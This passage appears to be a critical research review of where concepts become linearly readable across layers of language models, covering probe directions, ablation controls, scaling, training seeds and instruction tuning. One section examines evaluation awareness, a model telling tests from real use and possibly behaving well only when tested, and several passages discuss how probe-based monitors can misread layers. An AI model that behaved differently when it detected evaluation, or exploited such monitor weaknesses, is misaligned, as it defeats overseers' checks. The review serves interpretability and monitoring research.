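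In version 1, Henry reported that all 563 trials were positive and concluded that they supported the prediction. In version 2, he withdrew that conclusion because the comparison lacked adequate controls, and he left the question to later work. The main difficulty is telling whether a match is specific to the concept or only reflects a match between the layers. Whole layers already tend to match by position, as in Wolfram and Schein's diagonal pattern, so a rotation that aligns two such layers could also bring many unrelated directions closer together. A useful control would test whether directions unrelated to the concept match equally well.

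### How far the direction turns

Henry measured how much a concept's direction changes with depth by taking the cosine between the difference-of-means directions at the first and last layers of each region. The cosine averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations, an angle of about 73 degrees, and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. The direction turned substantially in every model, with average cosines from 0.10 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B.

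Some turning would appear even if the true direction stayed fixed, because each estimate uses a limited number of examples. Henry split the examples in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and found an average cosine of 0.970 between the two in seven models. Sampling noise therefore seems to explain little of the turning. But he measured the noise at the peak, where the signal is strongest, and estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier.

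The average of 0.285 also depends partly on how the detector divides the network into regions. Wider regions leave more room for turning, so merging or splitting regions would change the average even if the model stayed the same. The largest turn between neighbouring layers hardly depends on region width, and it averaged about 52 degrees, so the evidence for turning is still fairly strong.

Because the direction turns, a monitor that moves to another layer of the same model usually needs a newly fitted probe. On average, a direction from the start of a region would capture less than 30% of the distance between the class averages at the region's end. The direction can also point the wrong way. Henry ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no turn, but a monitor using the reversed direction would give its highest scores to the harmless texts.

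Another problem is that a set of examples large enough for one model family may be too small for another. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, the directions from the two halves of the examples had a cosine similarity of only 0.76, although a trained probe could detect the concepts almost perfectly. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction.

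In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, a post about the first versions of the papers, Henry warns that a probe at the wrong layer reads noise instead of the signal. His later results suggest that small errors matter less than this implies. In eight models, choosing the layer after a region separately on each half of the examples gave the same layer in only 55% of cases, but choosing it on one half and testing it on the other hardly changed its advantage over the peak. Sadeghi and Becker's probes likewise lost almost no performance at a fixed depth. The exact layer seems to matter little as long as the probe is fitted at that layer.

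### Removing the direction

Removing a direction tests whether later layers depend on it. For a direction u of length 1, Henry replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

and measures how much separation remains at the model's last layer. Removing the concept's direction at a single layer, the most effective one his method identified, reduced the final separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. This average leaves out 21 combinations in which removal did not reduce separation at all, most of them from two GPT-2 models. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the direction increased the separation for 12 of the 17 concepts, and Henry has no explanation for this.

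Henry had expected a concept's direction to be most useful once it had stopped turning, just after the end of a region. Removing the direction there reduced the final separation more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). But the layer after a region is almost always deeper than the peak, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

The depth-matched control separates these two explanations. For each layer after a region, Henry chose another layer at nearly the same depth, whether or not the direction had settled there, and removed the concept's direction at that layer instead. His original choice did better in only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). The advantage therefore seems to come from depth alone. In an earlier version of the control, his method did better in 94.5% of the testable cases, but the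 comparison was unfair because his method removed the direction at 2.57 layers on average and the control removed it at only one.

The match is still imperfect. The last region always ends at the last layer, leaving no layers after it, so 453 of the 493 comparisons used at least one control layer from inside a region. In a separate test on 13 models, the chosen layers did better than random ones in 76.5% of cases overall, but in less than half of cases for three of the models.

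The evidence that the peaks themselves matter is partly circular. S measures the distance between the class averages, and the removed direction is the line between them, so removal always reduces the distance to zero at that layer. Only the effect on later layers is informative. Henry reports that 98% of the lowest-scoring regions passed a threshold of a 20-point reduction in separation, compared with 28% of layers far from any peak. But he chose the first group for high separation and the second for low separation, so some gap was inevitable. The ratio between the two groups' pass rates also ranges from about 1.7 to 20, depending on the threshold.

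A small pilot avoided this problem by measuring changes in the model's next-token predictions. Removing the concept's direction had a specific effect in 27 of 28 models, but removing it at a peak had no more effect than at a matched control layer. The directions seem to influence behaviour, but there is no sign that their influence is strongest where separation peaks.

Henry also predicted that the middle of a region would be the best place to suppress a concept with little damage to the model's other abilities. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, suppression worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed, and the damage was smallest in late layers. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. The first three families are older and share design features that the others lack, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

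Henry reports that version 2 confirms none of his seven predictions. He designed the peak detector partly on the same data he used to test them. He also made all the judgements himself, though anyone can check them because he has released the data and code. The order results cover only base models of up to 14 billion parameters, read at the last token of a text, whereas monitors usually run on larger, instruction-tuned models throughout a conversation.

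## Whether the depth moves as models grow

The theoretical case for a fixed relative depth is strongest within a family, where models of different sizes share a design, a developer and usually much of their training data. Comparisons within a family should therefore be the cleanest test of the claim. Existing comparisons disagree about whether concepts form earlier, later or at the same relative depth in larger models. Much of the reported shift could come from noise or from how researchers count layers.

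### Evaluation awareness in three families

The largest shift concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied linear probes to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and reported that the evaluation-awareness signal grows with model size along a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested this claim with more sizes per family and recorded the depth at which the signal peaked in each model.

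Manek used the method of *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which studied one 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At each layer, Manek computed a difference-of-means direction from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts. Each pair had one prompt representing a test and one representing real use. The activations came from a single token in each prompt, an appended answer such as "A" or "B". Manek then scored 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half tests and half real use, by projecting the activation at every token of the item onto the direction and averaging the results.

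| Model | Layers | Peak depth | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.330 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.960 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 0.970 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0.304 | 0.586 |
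| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.430 | 0.694 |

The AUROC does not rise steadily with model size in any of the families, which counts against a universal power law. Manek's main conclusion is that in Qwen and Gemma the peak moves from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones. The proposed explanation is that small models rely on local cues that become readable only after a lot of processing, while large models represent the test as a general property of the prompt from early on.

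### Reasons to doubt the shift

The evidence that larger models peak earlier is weak. Qwen's smallest model peaks much earlier than the next two, and Gemma's 9B model peaks later than its 2B model. The larger model peaks earlier in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of Qwen models, but putting the six depths in random order would produce at least 10 such pairs about 23% of the time. The number of layers also can't fully explain where the peaks fall. Qwen's 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so they should peak at the same layer whether the peak stays at a fixed relative depth, a fixed distance from the input or a fixed distance from the output, but they peak at about layers 27 and 16, respectively.

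Noise could account for some of this. With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. When two layers are tested on the same items, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so the gap between their scores is somewhat more certain than either score alone. But if an early layer and a late layer score within 0.02 or 0.03 of each other, chance could easily move the peak from the early layer to the late one, or the reverse. Manek doesn't report error bars or the scores at other layers, so the size of the gap is unknown.

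The evidence from Gemma is especially thin. The 27B model's AUROC of 0.586 is only three standard errors above chance, and it is the highest of 46 layers. Henry found that 250 pairs were too few to estimate a stable direction in Gemma-2-2B, and Manek used 203. Gemma 2 models seem to need more pairs because they spread the difference between two classes over many more directions than other families do, which makes the average difference harder to estimate.

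The sign of the score raises another problem. Manek's direction points from real use towards tests, so a working probe should give tests the higher scores. But Manek counts real use as the positive class, so the AUROC of a working probe would be below 0.5, and all 11 peaks are above 0.5. Either Manek flipped the low values, so that 0.2 became 0.8, or the probe ranks the items backwards at every peak. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction comes from answer tokens and the scores from whole prompts. But the location of the peak may depend on whether the values were flipped. Without flipping, a layer with an AUROC of 0.6 would be chosen as the peak over a layer with 0.2, even though the layer with 0.2 separates the classes better.

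Manek reads the residual stream before each layer and states that the layer numbers start at 1. Taken literally, this puts the 14B model's peak, at 1/48, at the token embedding, where no information has yet passed between tokens. An answer token such as "A" has the same activation there whatever prompt it follows. The direction could then only be the difference between the embeddings of the answers, such as "A" and "B", and if each answer were equally common in both classes, there would be no direction. An item's score would depend only on which tokens it contains and how often. An AUROC of 0.754 would then reflect a difference in vocabulary between the two halves of the benchmark and would not show that the model had recognised a test.

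The late peaks suggest that the layers are numbered from 0 instead. Three of these peaks fall at 27/28, 35/36 and 41/42, and none falls at exactly 1. If the numbers start at 0, those three are the last readings available in their models, a natural place for a late peak. The 14B model's peak would then come after one layer and the 32B model's after two. One or two layers leave some room for context to matter, but very little for the general sense of being in a test that Manek proposes. The wording of the items is still the simpler explanation.

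Models that peak early don't reliably give better answers. Manek asked the models directly whether each item came from a test or from real use. Among the Qwen models, the 14B and 32B, which peak early, were right about 62% and 59% of the time, while the 1.5B and 3B were right slightly less than 50% of the time. The Gemma models showed the opposite pattern. The 2B, which peaks late, was right 77% of the time, more than any other model, while the 27B was near chance.

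### Hallucination probes in seven models

Peaks are even more scattered for another concept that matters to safety, whether the model's answer will be wrong. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict wrong answers from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

| Model | Layers | Depth of best layer | AUROC before answering |
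|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.09 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.45 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.47 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0.59 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.25 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.85 | 0.630 |

Roy and colleagues say the best layer varies systematically with scale and architecture. Within Pythia, the only family here with more than two sizes, its relative depth goes from 0.45 to 0, then to 0.47, then to 0.25 as the models grow. They call the Pythia-6.9B result anomalous, and they caution that the Pythia-410M result, which puts the best layer at the embedding (depth 0), may be an artifact of how they extracted the activations.

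The second doubt is well founded, because the embedding of a prompt's last token encodes only which token it is. If every prompt ends in the same way, for example with a question mark or the word "Answer:", the probe receives identical input for every question and can't do better than chance. An AUROC of 0.631 would then have to come from an error. If the endings vary, the probe could be using the last word of the question.

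The other peaks aren't much more reliable. Pythia-160M answered only 48 questions (9.6%) correctly, so the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.04. Its score of 0.481 is indistinguishable from guessing, which makes its "best layer" meaningless. The seven probes also learn somewhat different things, because the labels depend on each model's own mistakes. GPT-2 Small was right on 13% of the questions and Qwen on 64%, so a question labeled as a hallucination for one model is often labeled as correct for the other. Even perfect measurements of depth would therefore not compare the same concept across the seven models.

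### The Pythia ladder

Henry's companion paper on Geometric Evolution Maps covers eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which is a better set of models for this question. It also averages over 17 concepts instead of using one. It measures depth at the first layer after a concept's shallowest region ends, rather than at the peak. The table shows the published averages, which number the first layer's output 0, and the same averages with that layer numbered 1.

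| Model | Layers | Depth, counting from 0 | Depth, counting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.627 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.392 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.424 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.588 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.559 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.467 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.331 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 0.412 | 0.44 |

The published depth, which uses each concept's shallowest region, falls from 0.627 in the smallest model to 0.412 in the largest, with several reversals in between. When Henry uses the highest-scoring region instead, the depth rises from 0.725 to 0.874, and with the deepest region it rises from 0.833 to 0.972. He concludes that the direction of the trend depends on the convention for choosing a region, and he has withdrawn version 1's claim that depth increases.

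The two increases come almost entirely from the way he counts layers. If the first layer is number 0, the last of six layers has a depth of 5/6, or 0.833, and the last of 36 has a depth of 35/36, or 0.972. These are exactly the depths given for the end of the deepest region, which always runs to the last layer. Counting from 1 adds 1/6 to depths in the smallest model but only 1/36 in the largest. The deepest region then ends at a depth of 1 in both models, and the highest-scoring region has nearly the same depth in both, 0.89 in the smallest and 0.90 in the largest.

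The decrease for the shallowest region remains after the change and is even larger, from 0.79 to 0.44. But nearly all of it happens between the two smallest models. From 160 million parameters to 12 billion, the net change is only from 0.48 to 0.44. The 70M model has six layers, which leaves little room for separate regions. When a concept has a single region covering the whole network, that region ends at the last layer and pulls the average towards 1. The 70M model's average may therefore be high because the model has few layers, not because its concepts take longer to form.

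Comparing models with the same number of layers gives a rough idea of how much the measure varies for reasons other than layer count. The depth is 0.13 later in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-410M (both 24 layers), and 0.14 earlier in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-2.8B (both 32 layers). Given differences this large, a net change of 0.04 is no evidence of a trend. The Pythia series is compatible with a roughly constant average depth above the smallest size, but the depth varies so much between models that one model's depth is a poor predictor of the next one's.

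### Profiles with two peaks

The depth at which accuracy peaks can change a lot between models even when the rises and falls in accuracy stay at the same depths. For example, *Character Information in Language Models* tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, probing the last token of prompts such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' to see whether the answer was readable. Accuracy has an early peak at about 10% of the depth and averages about 0.75 over the first quarter of the network, regardless of model size. It rises again past the halfway point, and this second rise is much larger in larger models.

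To isolate the effect of asking, the study compared these prompts with sentences that mention the word but ask nothing about it. For all four tasks that depend on the question, the difference between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size. This growth occurred only in late layers, and the trend in the first quarter of the network was indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose the early peak reaches 0.75 in every model, while the late one reaches 0.70 in a small model and 0.85 in a large one. The highest point then moves from a relative depth of about 0.1 to perhaps 0.8, although both signals stay at the same depth. The reverse could have happened in Manek's Qwen models. Tests may differ from real use both in their wording, which is readable early, and in something that becomes readable late. If so, a slight weakening of the late signal would be enough to move the peak from a relative depth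 of 0.97 to 0.02. The AUROC at the peak does fall from 0.79 in the 3B model to 0.75 in the 14B model, as expected under this explanation, but confirming it would require the scores at every layer.

The late signal may also start earlier in larger models. For the task of naming a word's most frequent letter, the study measured the depth at which the answer became more readable at the end of the prompt than at the word itself. The median was 0.77 in the eight smaller models and 0.59 in the eight larger ones. The other three comparisons of this kind showed differences in the same direction, but they were not significant, and the study treats the result as exploratory.

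This study also includes two models that are not standard transformers. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B combines attention with recurrent layers. Both have the early peak. This is early evidence that such designs keep the same broad profile, but the study tested only one model of each kind and probed only 12 layers in each, so it doesn't establish where their concepts form.

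In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave short texts to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and trained classifiers at each layer. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two things, such as a church and an organ, peaked in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies in layers 10 to 15. This order fits the usual picture, in which simple properties come before more abstract ones. In a much larger model, Bogdan found two peaks.

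In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and at layers 25 to 33. The first peak is at nearly the same layer numbers as in the small model, which fits counting from the input. The second fits stretching, which would move the small model's layers 8 to 12 to layers 23 to 34. A researcher who looked at only one peak could therefore find support for either rule, depending on which peak it was.

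The comparison is limited because only the large model had instruction tuning, so size isn't the only difference. Some tests were also small, with 60 word pairs in one and 50 analogies in another. The two peaks are clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to the residual stream. The stream itself, which most monitors read, can retain information through the dip between the peaks. Still, the double peak appeared in all four experiments on relations and analogies. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used a different method, sparse autoencoders, and found a similar pattern in which features from early layers re-emerge in later ones.

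Bogdan also made the peaks deeper without changing the model, by adding about 100 words of filler after the text of interest. When he probed the last word, the best layers were consistently deeper than without the filler. In the 70B model, relations from before the filler were most readable in the residual stream around layer 35, or 0.44 of the depth. The same filler placed before the text had almost no effect. The best layer for a monitor that reads the latest token of a long conversation may therefore depend on both the model and how long ago the relevant sentence appeared.

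The largest model in any of these depth comparisons has 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of proprietary models such as Claude or GPT, so they cannot run the same comparisons on the most capable systems.

### Old work spread over more layers

The strongest evidence for a stable relative depth within a family does not involve concepts at all. Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether a deeper model's extra layers do new work or spread the old work over more steps. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, with 48, and trained a separate linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in all. For the map f from layer m of the small model to layer l of the large one, the error is

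$$\text{error}(l,m) = \frac{\left\| h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}\!\left(h_m^{1.5B}\right) \right\|}{\left\| h_l^{14B} \right\|}$$

An error of 0 means the map predicts the large model's activations perfectly. The errors were lowest along a diagonal, so that layer 14 of the small model, for example, best predicts roughly layer 24 of the large one. If the large model had used its 20 extra layers for new work, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is closer to a stretched version of the small one than to a model with new stages added.

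This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the diagonal is visible in a chart, but its slope was not measured. Some groups of layers were also easier to predict than others, which could hide places where the matching layers are not at proportional depths. The stretching looks less even between models from different families. For example, the early layers of the 70B and 7B models seemed to match almost one to one.

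The pair is still useful because Manek's table includes both models. On the diagonal, where relative depth is equal, layer 27 of the 1.5B model corresponds to about layer 46 of the 14B model. But Manek finds that evaluation awareness peaks at layer 27 in the 1.5B model and at layer 1 in the 14B model.

The two results can both be true. A single concept may account for very little of the variation in the activations, so two models can match layer by layer even if one concept is most readable early in one model and late in the other. The late signal in the 14B model may also still be where the diagonal predicts, with an early signal now narrowly stronger. The AUROC at layer 46 would help distinguish these explanations. A value just below 0.754 would mean the late signal had hardly changed, while a value near 0.5 would mean this probe could no longer read the concept there.

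## Repeated training runs, checkpoints and fine-tuning

Nearly all comparisons between model sizes use one training run per model. In Henry's results, for example, concepts form later in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-410M, although both have 24 layers. Some of that gap might also appear between two copies of Pythia-410M that differ only by chance. To measure how much, researchers need several runs of the same training recipe, and they need to separate three sources of variation that papers often merge.

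The probe seed is the random number that sets a probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The training seed does the same for the language model. Results also depend on how far training has progressed, which researchers study using checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

### Refitting the probe

The probe seed matters only if the fitting procedure is random. A difference-of-means direction has no seed, because it is computed by subtraction. Logistic regression normally has one best solution, so its seed stops mattering if training runs for long enough. A probe with its own hidden layers can reach a different solution with each seed.

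In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used a probe of that kind to read parts of speech from ELMo, the model that Hewitt and Liang had tested. With one probe seed, accuracy was 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second. With another seed, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the better layer changed although ELMo and the examples were the same. The second layer's gain of 0.17 points between seeds is about 96 of the 56,684 words in the test set.

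Their alternative to accuracy is description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

The receiver also needs the probe, and one way to account for this is to build it up as the labels arrive. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, use it to encode the next block, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue until the end. The total is

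$$\text{description length} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where K is the number of possible labels, n₁ the number of labels in the first block, and B the number of blocks. The last term uses the probability that the probe fitted to all earlier blocks gives to the correct label y_j when it reads the activation h_j. A layer gets a short description length if a probe can learn the concept from few examples, whereas accuracy reflects only how well the probe does in the end.

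By this measure, the first layer needed about 96,000 bits and the second about 115,000, compared with roughly 5 million without a probe. The results for the two layers remained well separated across five probe seeds.

A stable ranking is not necessarily correct. ELMo's second layer is better for parts of speech by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, but the first is better by description length. Voita and Titov also computed description length in a second way, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Across a wider set of seven tasks, the two methods differed on which layer was better for two, naming entities and classifying relations, where the layers had similar results.

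The probe seed matters more when the set of examples is small. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) fitted linear probes to 48 sentences and stopped after 100 passes through the data. With three different probe seeds, accuracy at the same layer of one Gemma model was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. Variation that large could easily change which layer scores highest when accuracy is fairly similar across layers.

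### Retraining the model

Retraining a language model takes far more compute than refitting a probe, so most of the evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are shuffled into batches, so the runs cannot separate the two effects.

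Probes tested the models for seven properties: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, word meanings, links between mentions of the same thing, sentiment and topic. The scores, and how they changed during training, were similar across seeds. But runs with similar scores can still give different answers. On multiple-choice questions, the agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

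These scores do not show where in the model the information is. Like Tenney and colleagues' probe for BERT, this one combines all the layers and learns how much weight to give each. If sentiment were readable only at layer 6 in one run and only at layer 12 in another, the probe could adjust its weights and score equally well on both. Tenney and colleagues used the weights to calculate depths, whereas van der Wal and colleagues report how well the probe performs. Their results therefore show that the runs learn about the same amount, but not that they learn it at the same depth.

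Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and drops in accuracy. Their weight statistics became unusual well before accuracy fell. A developer who trains a model only once could get such a run, so it would be useful to know whether concepts form at unusual depths in outlier runs.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token predictions of five runs at each of these sizes. Late in training, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike in their predictions, but runs of the smallest models did not. Chizat's theory also predicts closer agreement between runs in larger models, but it concerns the path through the layers, which can't be inferred from predictions alone.

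### Layers, neurons and attention heads across seeds

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), a study of whether training on formal proofs before ordinary text helps a model, provides more direct evidence about layers. In a side experiment, it trained a 14-layer model with three seeds on 10 billion tokens of text and computed the CKA similarity for each of the 91 pairs of layers within each run. These values had an average correlation of 0.9955 between runs and typically differed by 0.014.

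Groups of similar layers therefore begin and end at about the same depth in each run, as one would expect if concepts form at stable depths. The correlation is only limited evidence of this, because neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones in almost any model, and a single concept has little influence on CKA. The versions first trained on proofs or other symbolic data also had correlations above 0.99, but they all kept their layers from that earlier training, so the seed changed fewer of their starting weights.

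In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, across five runs of GPT-2. For each neuron in one run, they searched the others for the neuron whose activity correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if this correlation exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2-medium passed, and the share was between 1% and 5% in all three models they tested. Yet a neuron's closest match tended to be at a similar depth, even when the match was weak.

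Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, show much the same pattern. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They did 50 runs each for models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and five each for models with 12. They matched heads between runs by comparing which tokens each head attended to. When a head could match one in any layer of the other run, most matched one in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

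Attention heads also differed most between runs in the middle layers. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match in the same layer of another run fell from about 1.0 at layer 1 to 0.70 at layer 5. Many monitors use the middle layers, but they read the residual stream rather than single heads, and Bali and colleagues found the stream considerably more stable. The comparison is loose because they used CKA for the stream and a different measure for the heads. Their finding still fits Chizat's analysis, in which the path as a whole is steady even though individual layers are erratic.

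Attention heads in the deeper models matched better between runs when Bali and colleagues trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for large language models, instead of the older Adam. The least stable layer was in about the same place with both optimisers.

These comparisons test whether depth is repeatable across runs, but not whether it scales with model size, because the models compared have the same number of layers. Bali and colleagues offer one hint about scaling. They mapped heads from all their configurations in two dimensions by similarity of behavior, and heads at similar relative depths clustered together even when their models had different numbers of layers. However, the clusters were judged by eye, and the deepest model has only 12 layers.

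### The missing measurement

Very few studies report the depth of a named concept separately for each training seed. PolyPythias covers labelled concepts in repeated runs but pools the layers. Studies of neurons, attention heads and layer similarity report depths, but not for labelled concepts. The usual variation in a concept's depth between runs of the same training recipe is therefore unknown, which makes a difference in depth between two models hard to interpret.

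Suppose a concept's depth varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and about one pair of runs in 20 would differ by at least 0.14, as Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B do in Henry's results. If the standard deviation were 0.10, about one pair in three would differ by that much. Averaging over many concepts, as Henry does, should reduce the spread, but only to the extent that the concepts vary independently.

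The PolyPythias models are public, so filling this gap would mostly take computing time. A researcher could fit a probe at each of the 24 layers in all ten 410M runs, using the same examples and a method that needs no random seed, such as difference of means. Any differences between runs would then come from training or from sampling error due to the finite set of examples.

### Depth during training

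A model can learn to represent a property long before its layers stop changing. In PolyPythias, probe scores began to rise around training step 1,000 and were mostly stable by step 10,000, out of 143,000. The probes themselves kept changing, and the angle between the probes for successive checkpoints was still about 20 degrees at the end of training. For a probe with a single direction, one turn of that size would reduce the distance between the class averages along that direction by only 6%, but several turns could add up. A probe used for monitoring may therefore need refitting after further training, even if the concept is as readable as before.

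The division of the network into stages also takes time. Early in training, nearly all the layers in Cheng and colleagues' models resembled one another. Distinct blocks of layers appeared later and became sharper over a run of about 100 billion tokens. The researchers compared seeds using checkpoints at 10 billion tokens, so the runs could still have diverged as the blocks sharpened. At the end of the long run, the model that had started with formal proofs still differed from the ordinary one, most of all in the middle layers.

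In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined the small GPT-2 runs at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers. The middle layers were again the least settled, with the lowest share between about a quarter and half of the way through the network. Only about 5% of all neurons were universal.

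Individual components can change while the computation they carry out stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. One circuit works out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Its steps remained stable over training and across model sizes even when different components took them over, and some components changed late in training. Larger models generally had more stable circuits.

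This is stronger evidence that the order of steps is stable than that their depth is. If a head at layer 8 starts performing a function that a head at layer 6 used to perform, the algorithm is the same but the result becomes available two layers later. Tracking a concept's full depth profile across checkpoints would show how often this happens, but the work on neurons and circuits does not do that.

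### Before and after instruction tuning

Lu and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. They probed each layer for who was leaving and also asked the models directly.

Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the best probe in four of five pairs of models, even though new probes were fitted to each model. The number of correct sentences fell from 46 to 36 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 45 to 40 in Qwen3-0.6B. It rose only in Gemma-4 E4B, from 29 to 32, which is within the variation between probe seeds. The smaller changes could be noise, but the drop in Llama-3.2-3B is probably too large to be.

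They also used patching to find where the information affects the answer. Patching replaces a sentence's activations at one layer with those from another sentence. The table gives the results for "promised"-type sentences, with relative depths in parentheses.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 18–20 (0.64–0.71) |
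| Qwen3-0.6B tuned | 28 | 19 (0.68) | 26 (0.93) |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 16 | 7 (0.44) | 9 (0.56) |
| Qwen3-14B tuned | 40 | 17 (0.43) | 27 (0.68) |

Tuning Qwen3-0.6B hardly moves the best layer for the probe, but it moves the best layer for patching much closer to the output. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning leaves the information readable at the same depth but delays the point at which the model can use it. A monitor could then stay at the same layer after tuning, but an intervention would need a later one. A late shift would also fit Wolfram and Schein's finding that tuning changed Gemma's later layers most on instruction prompts.

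Lu and colleagues base this conclusion on a single pair of models, since they did not run the patching experiment on a base version of Qwen3-14B or a tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Henry has withdrawn his earlier claim about instruction tuning, so his work doesn't supply the missing evidence. Lu and colleagues also began patching at the probe's best layer and moved only towards the output, so noise could make the best patching layer look later than the probe's but never earlier.

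The steady position of the probe's peak is also doubtful because a probe can learn which verbs go with which answer. All the German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, and the English and Chinese ones use only a few. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from the training examples, accuracy on these sentences dropped by at least 0.3 in every model except Qwen3-14B. The layer that hardly moved in Qwen3-0.6B may therefore be the one where the verb is easiest to identify. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy stayed above 0.9 with both familiar and new verbs from layer 12 to layer 25 (0.30 to 0.62 of the depth), so even there the exact position of the peak means little.

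## Evidence from changing the model's internal activity

An accurate probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about a concept, but only an intervention can show where the model uses that information. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe can often find a combination that separates two sets of examples even if no later layer responds to it.

Deleting a layer tests whether the model's output depends on that layer's update, and swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters, but neither method targets a particular concept. Patching replaces activations with those from another prompt, so it can target a concept if the two prompts differ only in that concept. Steering adds a concept's direction to the activations at one layer and tests whether later layers respond. If they do, the model can use the direction at that layer, but it may not normally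 do so.

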